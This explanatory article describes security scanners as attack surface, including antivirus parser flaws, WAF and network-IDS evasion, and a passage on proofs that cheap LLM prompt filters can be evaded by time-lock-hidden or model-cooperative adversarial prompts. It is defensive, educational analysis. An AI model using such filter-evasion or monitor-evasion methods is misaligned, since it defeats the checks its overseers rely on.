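# Security scanners as attack surface: antivirus engines, web application firewalls and language models

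## What a security scanner does and how it can fail

A security scanner is a program that reads untrusted input to judge, block or clean it before another system uses it. The most familiar kind is antivirus software, which examines files and emails. A web application firewall (WAF) examines the requests that browsers and other programs send to a website. More recently, companies have used language models to read emails, documents or prompts and flag the harmful ones. The protected system may be a laptop, a mail server, a web shop or another model.

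To protect a system from a hostile file, a scanner must open the file first. Anyone who can send input to the protected system can therefore send it to the scanner, which is also software and has bugs of its own. The scanner often parses files that the protected system would not. For example, an antivirus engine attached to a mail server has to parse RAR archives, even if the server only stores and forwards attachments.

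### An attachment in an antivirus engine

For example, a company's mail gateway might receive an email with an attachment called invoice.zip. The archive holds a Word document and a small Windows program compressed with a packer, a tool that hides a program's instructions until the program runs. An antivirus engine (the part of an antivirus product that unpacks, parses, emulates and matches files) checks incoming mail at the gateway. One such engine is ClamAV, an open-source program that Cisco maintains and that its developers designed especially for mail gateways.

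The engine separates the attachment from the message and guesses its type. The sender chose the file's name, so the name isn't reliable evidence. ClamAV uses the file's opening bytes, which follow a fixed pattern in many formats, and hints in the enclosing file (a PDF may label a stretch of bytes as JavaScript). It also uses the names of files inside a container. For example, it treats a Zip archive containing certain file names as a Word document, because modern Word documents are Zip archives.

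The scanner then unpacks the file layer by layer, since a Zip archive may contain a RAR archive that contains something else. The default settings in ClamAV's *clamd.conf* stop this at 17 layers, 10,000 files per container, 100 MB for any one file, 400 MB of data in all, or two minutes. These limits exist because a very small file can expand into an enormous one. Koret (2014), in *Breaking Antivirus Software*, a conference talk on flaws in antivirus engines, mentioned a 32 GB dummy file that compresses to about 3 MB. However, ClamAV does not scan a file above the size limit, and it does not flag the file either unless the administrator switches on an alert.

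Each extracted piece goes to a parser, code that turns raw bytes into structured data according to a format's rules. In the Word document, the parser finds the text, pictures and any macros. The engine also normalises web pages and scripts by rewriting them in one standard form, so that it does not need a separate pattern for every way of writing the same thing. ClamAV, for instance, converts HTML to lower case, and decodes strings and renames variables in JavaScript.

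The packed program is harder to scan because its bytes on disk reveal little. The engine may have a dedicated unpacking routine for a common packer. Otherwise, it can run the program in an emulator, a simulated processor inside the engine, until the program unpacks itself in simulated memory. According to Koret, most major engines contain several emulators for different processor families and scripting languages.

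The engine can only now compare what it has recovered with its signatures, the patterns that mark known malware. The method is old, but *AntiViruses under the Microscope*, by Botacin, Domingues and colleagues, traced ten popular Windows products as they ran and concluded that static checks like this one still provide most of their detection, even in products that also consult cloud services and monitor behaviour. If a signature matches, ClamAV's mail filter quarantines the message.

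Sometimes a scan ends without a verdict because the engine crashes, runs out of memory or does not respond. A scanner fails open if it then lets the input through, and fails closed if it blocks it. The same engine can do either. On an error, ClamAV's mail filter defers the message by default. Its on-access scanner, which checks files on a Linux machine as programs open them, allows access by default because ClamAV's developers feared that refusing could disrupt the whole system. Both defaults seem reasonable, since a late email is a nuisance but a computer that cannot open its own files may be useless.

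The engine in this example has to handle far more than Zip and Word files. ClamAV's published feature list has 31 entries for archives, disk images and other containers and ten for packers, not counting PDF, web pages and mail formats. It still includes installation packages for Symbian, a phone system that left the market over a decade ago. The list is long because the attacker picks the format, and will pick one that the recipient's machine can open and the scanner cannot. Koret also pointed to commercial pressure, since customers ask for support as soon as an exploit for a new format appears, and a slow vendor loses them. The engine has to handle malformed files too. A PDF reader can refuse a malformed document, but an antivirus engine has to work out what is in it because some other reader might open it.

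A mail filter can do all this from an ordinary user account, but a desktop antivirus product needs more access. Microsoft runs Defender Antivirus as Local System, an account with almost unlimited rights on a Windows machine, so that it can inspect everything there. Some information, such as the memory of other programs, is available only from the kernel, the core of the operating system, so products install kernel drivers too, as Botacin and colleagues describe. Repair also requires high privileges, since cleaning an infected program means rewriting it. In 2014 Koret reported that most engines, if not all, ran with the highest privileges, so anyone who exploited a bug in one gained control of the whole machine. Defender has since gained an optional sandbox, a restricted process that does the risky parsing, but Microsoft keeps the repair step outside it.

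### A request in a web application firewall

A WAF stands between the internet and a web application and reads each request before the application does. In the usual order described by Bod (2026), it first checks whether the sender is on a blocklist, has misbehaved recently, is sending too many requests, or has an address with a bad reputation. These checks take little computation and require little inspection of the request's content. The WAF then parses and inspects the requests that pass.

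Suppose a request to a shop's search page contains the search term `shoes%27/**/UnIoN/**/SeLeCt/**/password`. This is the start of an SQL injection, an attack in which the database runs part of the visitor's text as a command because the application carelessly pasted that text into a query. The web application firewall splits the request into address, headers, cookies and search term. It decodes the search term, turning `%27` into an apostrophe, then normalises it by lowercasing the letters and replacing each empty comment (`/**/`) with a space. The result, `shoes' union select password`, matches a rule that looks for "union select".

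The OWASP Core Rule Set is a free collection of rules that many WAFs use. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains that each matching rule adds to a request's score instead of blocking the request directly, and that the WAF compares the total with a threshold. Depending on the result and the configuration, the WAF lets the request through, blocks it, asks the visitor to solve a puzzle, or only logs it.

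LevelBlue's *Advanced Topic of the Week*, an extract from the handbook of the open-source WAF ModSecurity, explains that ModSecurity transforms a copy of the data, runs the rule on that copy and leaves the original unchanged. The application receives the original and decodes it in its own way. If the two programs interpret the same bytes differently, which is called a parsing discrepancy, the WAF checks a different request from the one the application processes.

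More normalisation does not necessarily help. In LevelBlue's *ModSecurity 2 explicit normalisation options*, ModSecurity's designer warned that the right transformation depends on how the application uses the data, and that a wrong one may help attackers avoid detection. For example, removing comments exposed the database attack above, but it can also hide a script planted in a web page. The markers `/*` and `*/` mean nothing in the body of a page, so an attacker can put the script between them. The WAF discards the script as a comment before it applies its rules, and the visitor's browser later runs it.

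### What a scanner adds to the system it protects

The attack surface of a system is all the code that an attacker can reach with input of their choosing. Its trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure alone is enough to break the system's security. A scanner usually enlarges both. When an engine opens attachments automatically, its parser for an obscure archive format is part of the attack surface, even if nobody at the company has ever used that format. If the parser runs as Local System, it is also part of the trusted computing base. Botacin and colleagues conclude that an antivirus product is viable only if its benefit exceeds the attack surface it adds. That is surely right, but nobody can determine either quantity just by examining the product's design.

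A standard for components on which everything else depends dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and asked a panel how to keep a malicious user away from the others' data. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson then compared GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, with this standard. Most of the system ran with the memory checks suspended, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and several teams had already broken into it.

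A reference monitor looks up a permission in a table, whereas a scanner has to work out what an untrusted file would do to another program, which is harder and takes more code. People still rely on scanners in much the same way as reference monitors, but a typical scanner falls short on all three counts.

The most obvious problem is that a scanner can be too large to test completely. *Windows Defender under the microscope* (Bulazel, 2018) puts the core engine of Microsoft's product at about 11 MB and more than 45,000 functions.

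Scanners do not fully meet the requirement that the check always happen. By default, ClamAV's on-access scanner skips files above 5 MB, and the engine raises no alert about encrypted archives. WAFs have similar limits. Bod reports that Amazon's service inspects only 8 to 64 KB of a request body, depending on configuration, and that an attacker who discovers the application server's own address may be able to bypass the WAF altogether. Under Anderson's rule for exemptions, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Applied to scanners, the rule means that the protected system must itself withstand whatever the scanner does not read.

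Vendors have worked hardest on preventing tampering, and their products guard their own processes and drivers against malware that tries to switch them off. This does little to stop a file from corrupting the engine that is parsing it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) had already observed that the large amount of privileged code in operating systems gives a malicious user many places to attack.

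### Four failures

The worst failure is takeover, in which input makes the scanner run the attacker's code or commands. For example, a law firm's mail gateway might unpack an archive with a false length field and write past the end of the memory set aside for the contents. This flaw, in which input overwrites a program's memory, is called memory corruption, and it can make the gateway run instructions from the archive. The attacker can then read the firm's mail, even though nobody at the firm has opened anything.

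Evasion is a less noticeable failure, in which the scanner passes harmful input because it does not recognise the threat or because it interprets the input differently from the system it protects. For example, an archive might contain two files named report.doc. The scanner examines the first, which is harmless, but the recipient's unpacking program keeps the second, which is harmful.

A scanner can also cause a loss of availability. Suppose a mail server receives forty archives that each expand into billions of zeros, and the scanner spends two minutes on each one. Legitimate mail stops if the scanner fails closed, which may be the attacker's goal, while failing open lets mail through unscanned, which the attacker can use to evade detection. Koret described an attack that keeps the engine busy with such archives and then sends a malicious file, which most products would let the user open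 in the meantime. A faulty update can also stop a scanner without any attacker being involved.

In the last kind of failure, an attacker misuses the scanner's own powers, which may not require a parser bug. Antivirus software can delete, move and lock files, so the attacker may only need to make it act on the wrong file. For example, a forum might keep all its comments in one database file. If a visitor posts a comment containing a harmless string that matches a virus signature, the next scan could quarantine the whole file and take the forum down.

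Different kinds of evidence show different things about these failures. A proof can establish what no scanner could do, however well built, but not how often that limit matters in practice. An audit, in which someone searches a product for flaws, can show that flaws exist but not that there are none. Anderson wrote that when a "tiger team" tries to break into a system and fails, the system's security is simply unknown. Nor does an audit show that criminals use the flaws it finds. In 2018 Microsoft acknowledged that researchers had found flaws in Defender's parsers that could let an attacker run code, but said it had seen no attacks in the wild actively targeting Defender. Experiments measure how often an attack succeeds, but only against the scanners and settings that the experimenters chose. Incidents are evidence of real attacks, but only of those that someone noticed and reported. Finding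 out whether scanners prevent more harm than they add requires statistics that compare organisations with and without them. Those statistics are hard to interpret because organisations that install scanners tend to differ in other ways too.

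## Theory: what a scanner cannot know about the system it protects

### Why no program can detect every virus

In the early 1980s Fred Cohen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, asked whether a program could examine any other program and determine without error whether it was a virus. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects others by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that such a detector cannot exist.

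Suppose that it does exist, and call it D. Given any program, D always finishes, answers either "virus" or "not a virus", and is always right. D is itself a program, so another program can contain a copy of it. Cohen described one called CV, for "contradictory virus", which works as follows:

1. CV runs D on CV's own code.
2. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing and goes on to some harmless task.
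3. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.

If D returns "virus", CV never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong. These are D's only possible answers, so no detector can always be right. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to prove that the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running, is also undecidable.

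The proof applies however fast the scanner is, but it rules out only a scanner that is always right. The contradiction disappears if D may sometimes answer "don't know", raise a false alarm or miss a virus. If D flagged CV, it would raise a false alarm about a program that nobody needs. Cohen suggested accepting both false alarms and misses so as to catch a large number of viruses.

Known malware is much easier to detect. Cohen's example virus wrote 1234567 on the first line of every file it infected so that it could recognise those files later. A scanner can stop every copy of that virus by refusing to run any file with that first line. An attacker who learns of the check can change the marker to 123456, and the defender then needs a second pattern. Antivirus signatures work in much the same way. They lag behind new malware, but they can catch most of what is in circulation as long as analysts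 have already seen it. Evans (2017) likewise argued in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility results leave room for methods that work well in practice.

Altered copies of a virus are harder to detect. Cohen described a virus that inserts random statements into each new copy of itself, and used another self-contradicting program to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether two such copies are equivalent. An engine can undo many disguises by normalising scripts and unpacking programs, but not all of them.

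Cohen (1987) argued in *Computer Viruses* that watching what a program does, instead of reading its code, does not avoid the problem, because viruses use the same services as legitimate programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself even meets Cohen's definition of a virus. However, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) showed that a monitor can enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions without error if it can observe every action and stop any of them. It does not need to predict whether the program will ever try a banned action, because it can stop the action when the program tries it. The two results are compatible because Cohen's monitor has to determine whether an ordinary action, such as writing to a file, serves a harmful purpose, whereas the other monitor only has to check a list.

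Amer and colleagues also extended the older theory to guards that check a language model's output. If the model can produce every finite string of text, a guard that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted exists if and only if some algorithm can decide what is forbidden. The same limit applies when the guard is a language model. Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and a perfect guard exists in theory as a table with a verdict for each one. But for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the right table for every length.

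### What a watcher on the network cannot see

Cohen's detector fails even though it can examine the whole program. A scanner on a network often has less information. A network intrusion detection system reads copies of packets, the small blocks of data that computers exchange. It raises an alarm when they match a known attack but does not block the traffic. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that packets alone do not contain enough information to determine what the receiving machine will do with them.

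Their main example concerns `phf`, a script on Unix web servers that attackers used to break in. A watcher can detect the attack by searching web requests for those three letters, as in `GET /cgi-bin/phf?`. The attacker therefore adds packets that the watcher will accept and the web server will not:

| Packet | Text | Watcher | Web server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `GET /cgi-bin/p` | accepts | accepts |
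| 2 | `leasedontdetectt` | accepts | does not accept |
| 3 | `h` | accepts | accepts |
| 4 | `is` | accepts | does not accept |
| 5 | `f` | accepts | accepts |
| 6 | `orme` | accepts | does not accept |
| 7 | `?` | accepts | accepts |

In an attack that Ptacek and Newsham called insertion, the watcher reconstructs `GET /cgi-bin/pleasedontdetectthisforme?`, which does not contain `phf`, and raises no alarm. The server reconstructs `GET /cgi-bin/phf?` and runs the script.

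An attacker can make the server miss a packet in several ways. Each packet carries a counter that every router on its path lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. If the watcher is a few routers closer to the attacker than the server is, the attacker can set the counter so that the packet reaches the watcher but not the server. The attacker can also give the packet a wrong checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damaged data. Most machines drop such a packet, but a watcher that doesn't verify checksums may accept it. The example is simplified. Real connections number their data so that the receiver can put it in order, and the inserted text has to fit that numbering.

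Ptacek and Newsham called an attack "evasion" when the server accepts a packet that the watcher rejects, the reverse of insertion. The watcher then loses part of the request and might be left with `GET /gin/f`. Both attacks are evasion in the broader sense of avoiding detection. Making the watcher stricter reduces its exposure to insertion but increases its exposure to the reverse attack, and making it more lenient does the opposite, so it has to be exactly as strict as the server.

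A scanner watching network traffic cannot tell from the packets alone how the receiving machine will handle them. For example, a sender can split a packet into overlapping fragments that contain different data for the same bytes. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data, while Linux and several other systems kept the newer data in some arrangements. The same fragments could therefore form an attack on one machine and a harmless request on another. They listed nine such ambiguities, and a scanner might be able to resolve each of them if it had reliable information about the network's layout or the receiving machine's software and settings. Other facts change from moment to moment. A machine that has run out of memory, for instance, drops packets it would normally accept.

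A watcher often cannot identify a packet's sender either, which matters if it reacts to attacks. Some products made a router block the address an attack seemed to come from. An attacker could forge attack packets that appeared to come from the network's DNS servers, which machines use to look up internet addresses, and the product would then block those servers.

Ptacek and Newsham tested the commercial products RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and NFR (a monitoring engine that customers could turn into an intrusion detection system). They sent the `phf` request to a target machine in up to 27 ways and recorded whether each product raised an alarm. In most tests, a program on the target printed what had arrived, which showed whether an alarm was appropriate. All four products detected the plain request. None detected it in any test that split it into fragments, even when the fragments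 arrived in order, so an attacker could evade all four by fragmenting everything.

Ptacek and Newsham concluded that every product was vulnerable to insertion, evasion and denial of service, the three classes of attack they had defined. The evidence is uneven. They could run only 20 of the tests on NetRanger, which came with special hardware they did not have. The published tests cover only insertion and evasion, so the case for denial of service rests on the design of these systems, which must track the traffic of every machine on the network and which fail open.

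A mail gateway or web application firewall sits in the path of the traffic, so it can hold input back or rewrite it into a form with only one meaning. Researchers have also tested this kind of rewriting. If the scanner passes on the original input, it still has to predict how another program will interpret that input.

### Why nobody can always prove that two parsers agree

Proving that the scanner and the protected system interpret every input the same way would avoid these problems. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) used a classical result about formal languages to argue that, for many formats, no general method can prove this. Their approach is called language-theoretic security.

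In this theory, a format is a language, meaning the set of all its valid inputs. Two parsers are equivalent if they accept exactly the same inputs. Whether an algorithm can check equivalence depends on how complex the format is. Regular formats, the simplest, can be parsed with a fixed amount of memory. Deterministic context-free formats allow nesting, such as brackets within brackets, so the parser also needs a stack to track what is still open, but it never has to choose between several possible next steps. An algorithm can decide equivalence for both of these classes, but none can do so for context-free formats in general or for anything more expressive.

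No algorithm can always determine whether two context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings, produce the same strings, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. For any program, one can write a context-free grammar that produces every string except a complete and correct record of that program running until it stops. If the program never stops, no such record exists, and the grammar produces every string. An algorithm that could always compare two grammars could compare this one with a grammar that produces every string, and so determine whether the program stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can always do this.

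The result does not apply to some useful formats. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, includes among its examples JSON, a common text format for exchanging nested data, and fixed-length formats such as the packets of the telephone-network standard ATM. The result does apply to many other formats because they are more expressive than context-free. A format is more expressive than context-free if a value in one place determines the structure somewhere else, as a length field does by giving the number of bytes that follow. Web requests, internet packets and many file formats have length fields.

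The theorem applies to formats with no size limit. An IPv4 packet, the common type of internet packet, cannot exceed 65,535 bytes, so in principle one could compare two parsers by trying every possible packet. But there are more than 2<sup>524,280</sup> of them, which makes this impractical. More usefully, the theorem only rules out a method that works for every pair of parsers. Someone may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree, and there is much less to prove if the scanner uses the same parser as the protected system, with the same settings.

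Even a proof that two parsers accept the same inputs would not be enough, because they can still interpret an input differently. Sassaman and colleagues describe an attack on the certificates that vouch for a website's identity. The attacker, who owns badguy.com, requests a certificate for a name made up of `www.paypal.com`, a zero byte and `.badguy.com`. The certificate authority reads the whole name as a subdomain of badguy.com and signs the certificate. A vulnerable browser stops reading the name at the zero byte and accepts the certificate as PayPal's.

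Finding a difference between two parsers is much easier than ruling one out. Sassaman and colleagues give two parsers the same input and compare the structures they produce. A single difference may be enough for an attack, so the defender has to exclude all of them. A mail gateway's users may also open the same attachment in different programs. If those programs interpret it differently, no single interpretation by the gateway can match them all.

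Sassaman and colleagues argue that putting a monitor in front of a vulnerable system replaces the undecidable problem of recognising bad input with the undecidable problem of matching another program's behaviour, and may add exploitable bugs. They also write that undecidable problems have no good-enough 80/20 engineering solution. This does not follow from undecidability, since virus detection is also undecidable and signatures still stop a lot of malware. The claim is more plausible for a determined attacker, who can look for the cases that the scanner gets wrong.

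### Filters with less computing power than the model they guard

A filter on a language model's prompts usually has to use much less computing power than the model itself, because otherwise a company would be paying for two large models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that this difference can make the filter fail.

Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell these prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem requires the filter to let innocent prompts through with high probability, since a filter that blocked everything would never miss an attack.

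The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that are quick to seal but take a set amount of computation to open, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have candidates but haven't proved that no shortcut exists. Roughly, the adversarial prompt looks innocent but hides a request that the model has time to decode and the filter does not. ClamAV's time limit creates a similar imbalance, because the recipient's computer will run a program for as long as it takes.

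Ball and colleagues proved several variants. If the model cooperates with the attacker, through a shared secret key or a published one, the result no longer needs time-lock puzzles, only the weaker and more standard assumption that one-way functions or public-key encryption exist. It then covers every efficient filter, even one with more computing power than the model. Another variant covers filters on the model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model, but it applies to situations where harm is hard to recognise and neither the model nor the filter can look up the truth. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them can fail too.

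The theorem's main weakness as a guide to practice is that it proves only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, and they do not prove that any model in use would follow these prompts. But they point out that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have often preceded real attacks. Their example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that experts considered a theoretical edge case until attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

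The main theorem also does not rule out a filter about as powerful as the model, a filter with access to the model's internal workings, or a filter that uses little compute but stops most of the attacks people actually try. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be made trustworthy, and that a company with such a filter could use it in place of the model. These objections about trust and cost are reasonable, but they are not part of the proof. A company that can afford it could still run two copies of a model and have one judge the other's prompts.

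Summaries tend to omit these conditions. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) covers all protections, and the text below it says that such systems can never be completely safe. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) are closer to the theorem, since they limit the claim to alignment by input filtering alone, with a filter that uses substantially less computation than the model.

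### Limits of principle and limits of engineering

Better engineering cannot overcome Cohen's result or the one about parsers. But the limit that Ptacek and Newsham described depends on the scanner's position, and a second source of information about the receiving machine can reduce it. The filtering theorem depends on a gap in computing power, which can be closed by buying more.

Many failures do not come from these limits. The products that Ptacek and Newsham tested missed fragmented attacks because they did not reassemble the fragments properly, and some accepted packets with wrong checksums. Vendors could fix both. Takeover of a scanner is also an engineering problem. Cohen's CV makes the detector give a wrong answer without making it run CV's instructions. None of these theorems implies that a file must be able to corrupt the memory of the engine that parses it, although complicated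 formats make such bugs more likely.

We cannot infer from any of these results how often scanners fail. For their own theorem, Amer and colleagues show that a guard's errors on everyday outputs can be as rare as one likes, even when the policy is undecidable. Let P be the probability distribution of a model's everyday outputs, and let δ be any small positive number, such as 0.001. Some finite list of outputs has a total probability of more than 1 − δ under P. A guard that passes the permitted outputs on this list and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one with a probability below δ. However, no single algorithm can build such a guard from every list.

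But attackers choose their inputs, so a low average error is weak evidence of how well a scanner will stop them. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets something forbidden past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss this causes. For example, if one use in 10,000 is an attack, half the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $100,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. The theorems don't provide these three numbers, which can only come from observing real scanners and real attacks.

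## Audits: flaws found inside antivirus engines

Since 2005, auditors have found that a malicious file could take over many of the best-known antivirus engines when they parsed it. The auditors often worked alone and used ordinary methods. The flaws behind these takeovers are avoidable in theory, and most involve memory corruption. They are similar enough that one example explains many of them.

### How a size field can lead to takeover

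Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported a flaw in Symantec's engine (Ormandy, 2016). The flaw was in the routine that unpacks programs compressed with ASPack, a commercial packer. Symantec fixed it soon afterwards.

A Windows program starts with a header that describes its layout. One field gives the total memory that the program will occupy when it runs. Others give the number of bytes that the file stores for each section, such as the program's data. In a normal program the sections fit inside the total, but whoever makes the file can write any number in any of these fields. In simplified form, an attack would go as follows:

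1. An email arrives with the program attached. Symantec's driver intercepts everything that the computer reads from or writes to its disk, so the scan begins as soon as the mail program saves the message.
2. The engine recognises ASPack and starts the unpacking routine.
3. The routine reads the total size from the header, say 70,000 bytes, and reserves that much memory.
4. It copies a section into the reserved memory. It takes the number of bytes from the section's own size field, say 90,000, and does not check whether they fit.
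5. The last 20,000 bytes overwrite whatever the system keeps in the neighbouring memory.
6. That memory may include the address of code that the processor will run later. The overwriting bytes come from the file, so the attacker may be able to replace this address with one that leads to instructions of their choice.
7. The processor runs those instructions with the same rights as the unpacking routine.

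Comparing the two sizes before copying would have prevented the flaw. On Linux and Mac computers the routine ran as root, the account with full rights over the machine, and on Windows Symantec had put it in the kernel. The recipient did not have to open the email, so Ormandy warned that a worm could use the flaw to spread through a company's computers.

The sixth step is often the hardest, because modern systems have defences against it. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads code at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker does not know which address to write. Compilers can also place a check value next to a function's return address, and the program stops if that value has changed. Both defences are standard, but auditors repeatedly found antivirus products without them.

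### Reading compiled code

In *Owning Anti-Virus*, a 2005 conference talk, Wheeler and Mehta showed how to find such flaws without a vendor's source code. They translated the compiled engine into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. They identified and named the small functions that the rest of the engine relies on, such as those that read from a file or reserve memory. Then they traced values from the scanned file through the code, looking for any that determined how much memory the engine reserved or how much data it copied.

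In one of their examples, the engine reads a length from the file, adds 24 to it, reserves that many bytes, and then reads the original number of bytes into the reserved space. This fails when the length is close to 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits in 32 bits. Adding 24 to that number makes it wrap around past zero, like an odometer, and gives 23. The engine reserves 23 bytes and tries to read more than four billion into them. Programmers call this an integer overflow. In an integer underflow, a subtraction goes below zero and wraps around to a huge number.

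Wheeler and Mehta reported flaws in the engines of Symantec, McAfee, Trend Micro, Computer Associates, F-Secure, Sophos and ClamAV. Each flaw let a remote attacker gain system-level access without a password or any action by the user. Trend Micro and F-Secure did not share engine code, but both had failed to check the length of a file name in ARJ archives, so separate teams can evidently make the same mistake when they implement the same format. Mistakes also spread through shared code, since other vendors and large internet providers used the Computer Associates library.

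Patching a parser with a signature has limits. McAfee's signature file included a pattern for malformed LHA archives, but such an archive could still trigger the parser's flaw if it also conformed to the format of a Windows program.

The seven vendors made up a large share of the market at the time. Wheeler and Mehta did not say how many engines they had examined without finding a flaw, so the failure rate is unknown.

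### Fuzzing and the first large counts

Thierry Zoller and Sergio Alvarez, researchers at the German consultancy n.runs, soon reported many more bugs. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers*, a news article from 2007, they had found hundreds in the parsers of antivirus and intrusion detection products. Some bugs let malware past the scanner, while others let a file run code inside it. Vendors often used one parser in several products, so one bug could affect all of them. Zoller thought the vendors could have found many of the bugs by analysing their own source code.

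A year later, *Antivirus tools 'pave way' for malware* (James, 2008) reported that n.runs now claimed to have found about 800 vulnerabilities over a few months, and several highly critical ones in every virus scanner on the market. If that was true, adding another scanner could make a network less safe.

Randy Abrams, director of technical education at the antivirus vendor ESET, told Dark Reading that the threat was "largely overblown", because malware inside an archive cannot do anything until it executes. He granted that a scanner might in theory execute it by accident. But the attack does not require anyone to run the archive's contents, because the archive's own structure can corrupt the engine that reads it.

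The figure of 800 is hard to assess, though. Xue's 2008 paper *Attacking Antivirus* counted only 165 antivirus vulnerabilities in the US government's National Vulnerability Database from 2004 to 2007. Perhaps n.runs counted a bug once for every product it affected, or perhaps most of its bugs never reached the database.

The database is also a poor measure of how unsafe the products were. It includes flaws outside the engine, such as installation folders that any user could alter. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2004 to 44 in 2005 and 60 in 2007, but perhaps only because more people were looking. Xue found 49 entries for ClamAV, the one engine whose source code researchers could easily read.

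Xue's own method was mainly fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs to find crashes. Antivirus software is unusually easy to fuzz because it scans an entire disk in one run, whereas a tester has to launch a media player again and again.

Xue recommended collecting sample files in as many formats as possible. A small program then replaces some of their bytes with values likely to cause trouble, such as the largest number a field can hold, and saves the altered files to a large disk. For formats such as Zip, the program may also have to recalculate the file's checksum, because an engine may reject a file with an incorrect checksum before parsing the rest. The tester attaches a debugger to record crashes, starts the scan and leaves it running overnight.

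After a crash, someone still has to work out whether an attacker could use it to run code. But the method found flaws in products from AhnLab, Trend Micro, Avast and ESET.

### Sophos in detail

Before the Symantec audit, Ormandy had studied Sophos's antivirus software as a spare-time project. Ormandy's first paper, in 2011, analysed how the product worked and which parts an attacker could reach. *Sophail*, published a year later, turned those findings into working attacks.

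One flaw was in the code Sophos's engine used for encrypted PDF files. Newer PDFs can specify the length of their encryption key, but the engine reserved only five bytes for the key, the fixed length in older documents. A longer key overwrote neighbouring memory. Any document with a longer key would cause this, even a well-formed one. The resulting attack took over a Mac as soon as an email arrived. Ormandy doubted that the code had ever decrypted a PDF, and pointed out that testing it on ordinary documents would have revealed the problem.

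Another flaw, unrelated to parsing, was in Sophos's Buffer Overflow Protection System, a feature meant to give Windows XP something like ASLR. It loaded a module into every program, normally at the same address each time. On newer versions of Windows, which had real ASLR, this gave attackers the predictable code that ASLR is supposed to deny them. The feature therefore made other programs on the computer easier to attack, even if Sophos's engine never scanned a malicious file.

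Ormandy also fuzzed the engine by flipping single bits in files, which produced hundreds of test cases that deserved further analysis. He had time to send Sophos only dozens of the most serious.

Sophos struggled with the number of flaws reported. It first estimated that it would need six months to fix a flaw that let an ordinary user take over the updating service, although the fix required only changing one folder's permissions. It later reduced the estimate to two months. When Ormandy sent the remaining flaws in September 2012, Sophos's engineers confirmed them within three days, but said they could not fix them all in one release and asked him to choose the most urgent. Ormandy came to believe that the engineers meant well but could not keep up with one cooperative researcher, let alone a hostile government.

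Ormandy advised customers to keep Sophos off important networks. His paper gives good reasons to distrust Sophos's code at the time, but it examined only that one product, so it does not show whether another antivirus product would be any safer.

### Sixteen products out of about nineteen

Koret's audit, which began in the summer of 2013, covered many more vendors. Koret mostly used the Linux versions of their engines and ran the command-line scanners on altered copies of ClamAV's test files, packed programs and a few other formats. The fuzzing system never had more than ten nodes, which Koret compared with the 300 machines Google considered a small start.

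For one early talk Koret fuzzed seven engines and found bugs in all of them:

| Engine | Result |
|---|---|
| ClamAV | one malformed program could stall the scan |
| F-Secure | one archive format could exhaust the memory |
| Avast | one possible takeover flaw |
| AVG | memory corruption in two archive formats |
| Comodo | two memory-corruption flaws |
| F-Prot | memory corruption in four unpacking routines |
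| Bitdefender | a very large number of bugs, many of them probably exploitable |

By 2014 Koret had found flaws in 16 of about 19 engines or products tested, though Koret gave the total from memory. This is the closest any of the audits comes to a failure rate, but it is rough. It counts flaws that only someone with an account on the machine could use, as well as flaws that a file from outside could trigger. It also mixes engines with the products built on them. Products from F-Secure, G Data and Qihoo 360 included Bitdefender's engine, so these did not fail independently.

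Some flaws were outside the parsers. Dr.Web downloaded its updates over an unencrypted connection and verified them with a simple checksum, which an attacker can calculate for any file. Someone on the same network could therefore have replaced part of the engine with their own code. Panda, BKAV, Kingsoft and Comodo had each loaded a library without ASLR into every program, as Sophos had.

Koret reported flaws to only a few vendors, including Avast, which paid for such reports, and the open-source project ClamAV. Koret refused to work for free for companies worth millions, and argued that earlier researchers had reported flaws responsibly without changing the industry. Some of the flaws were therefore still unpatched when Koret presented them in the talk. This left the products' users exposed, and outsiders often had no vendor confirmation of the findings.

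### Google's audits of ESET, Kaspersky and Symantec

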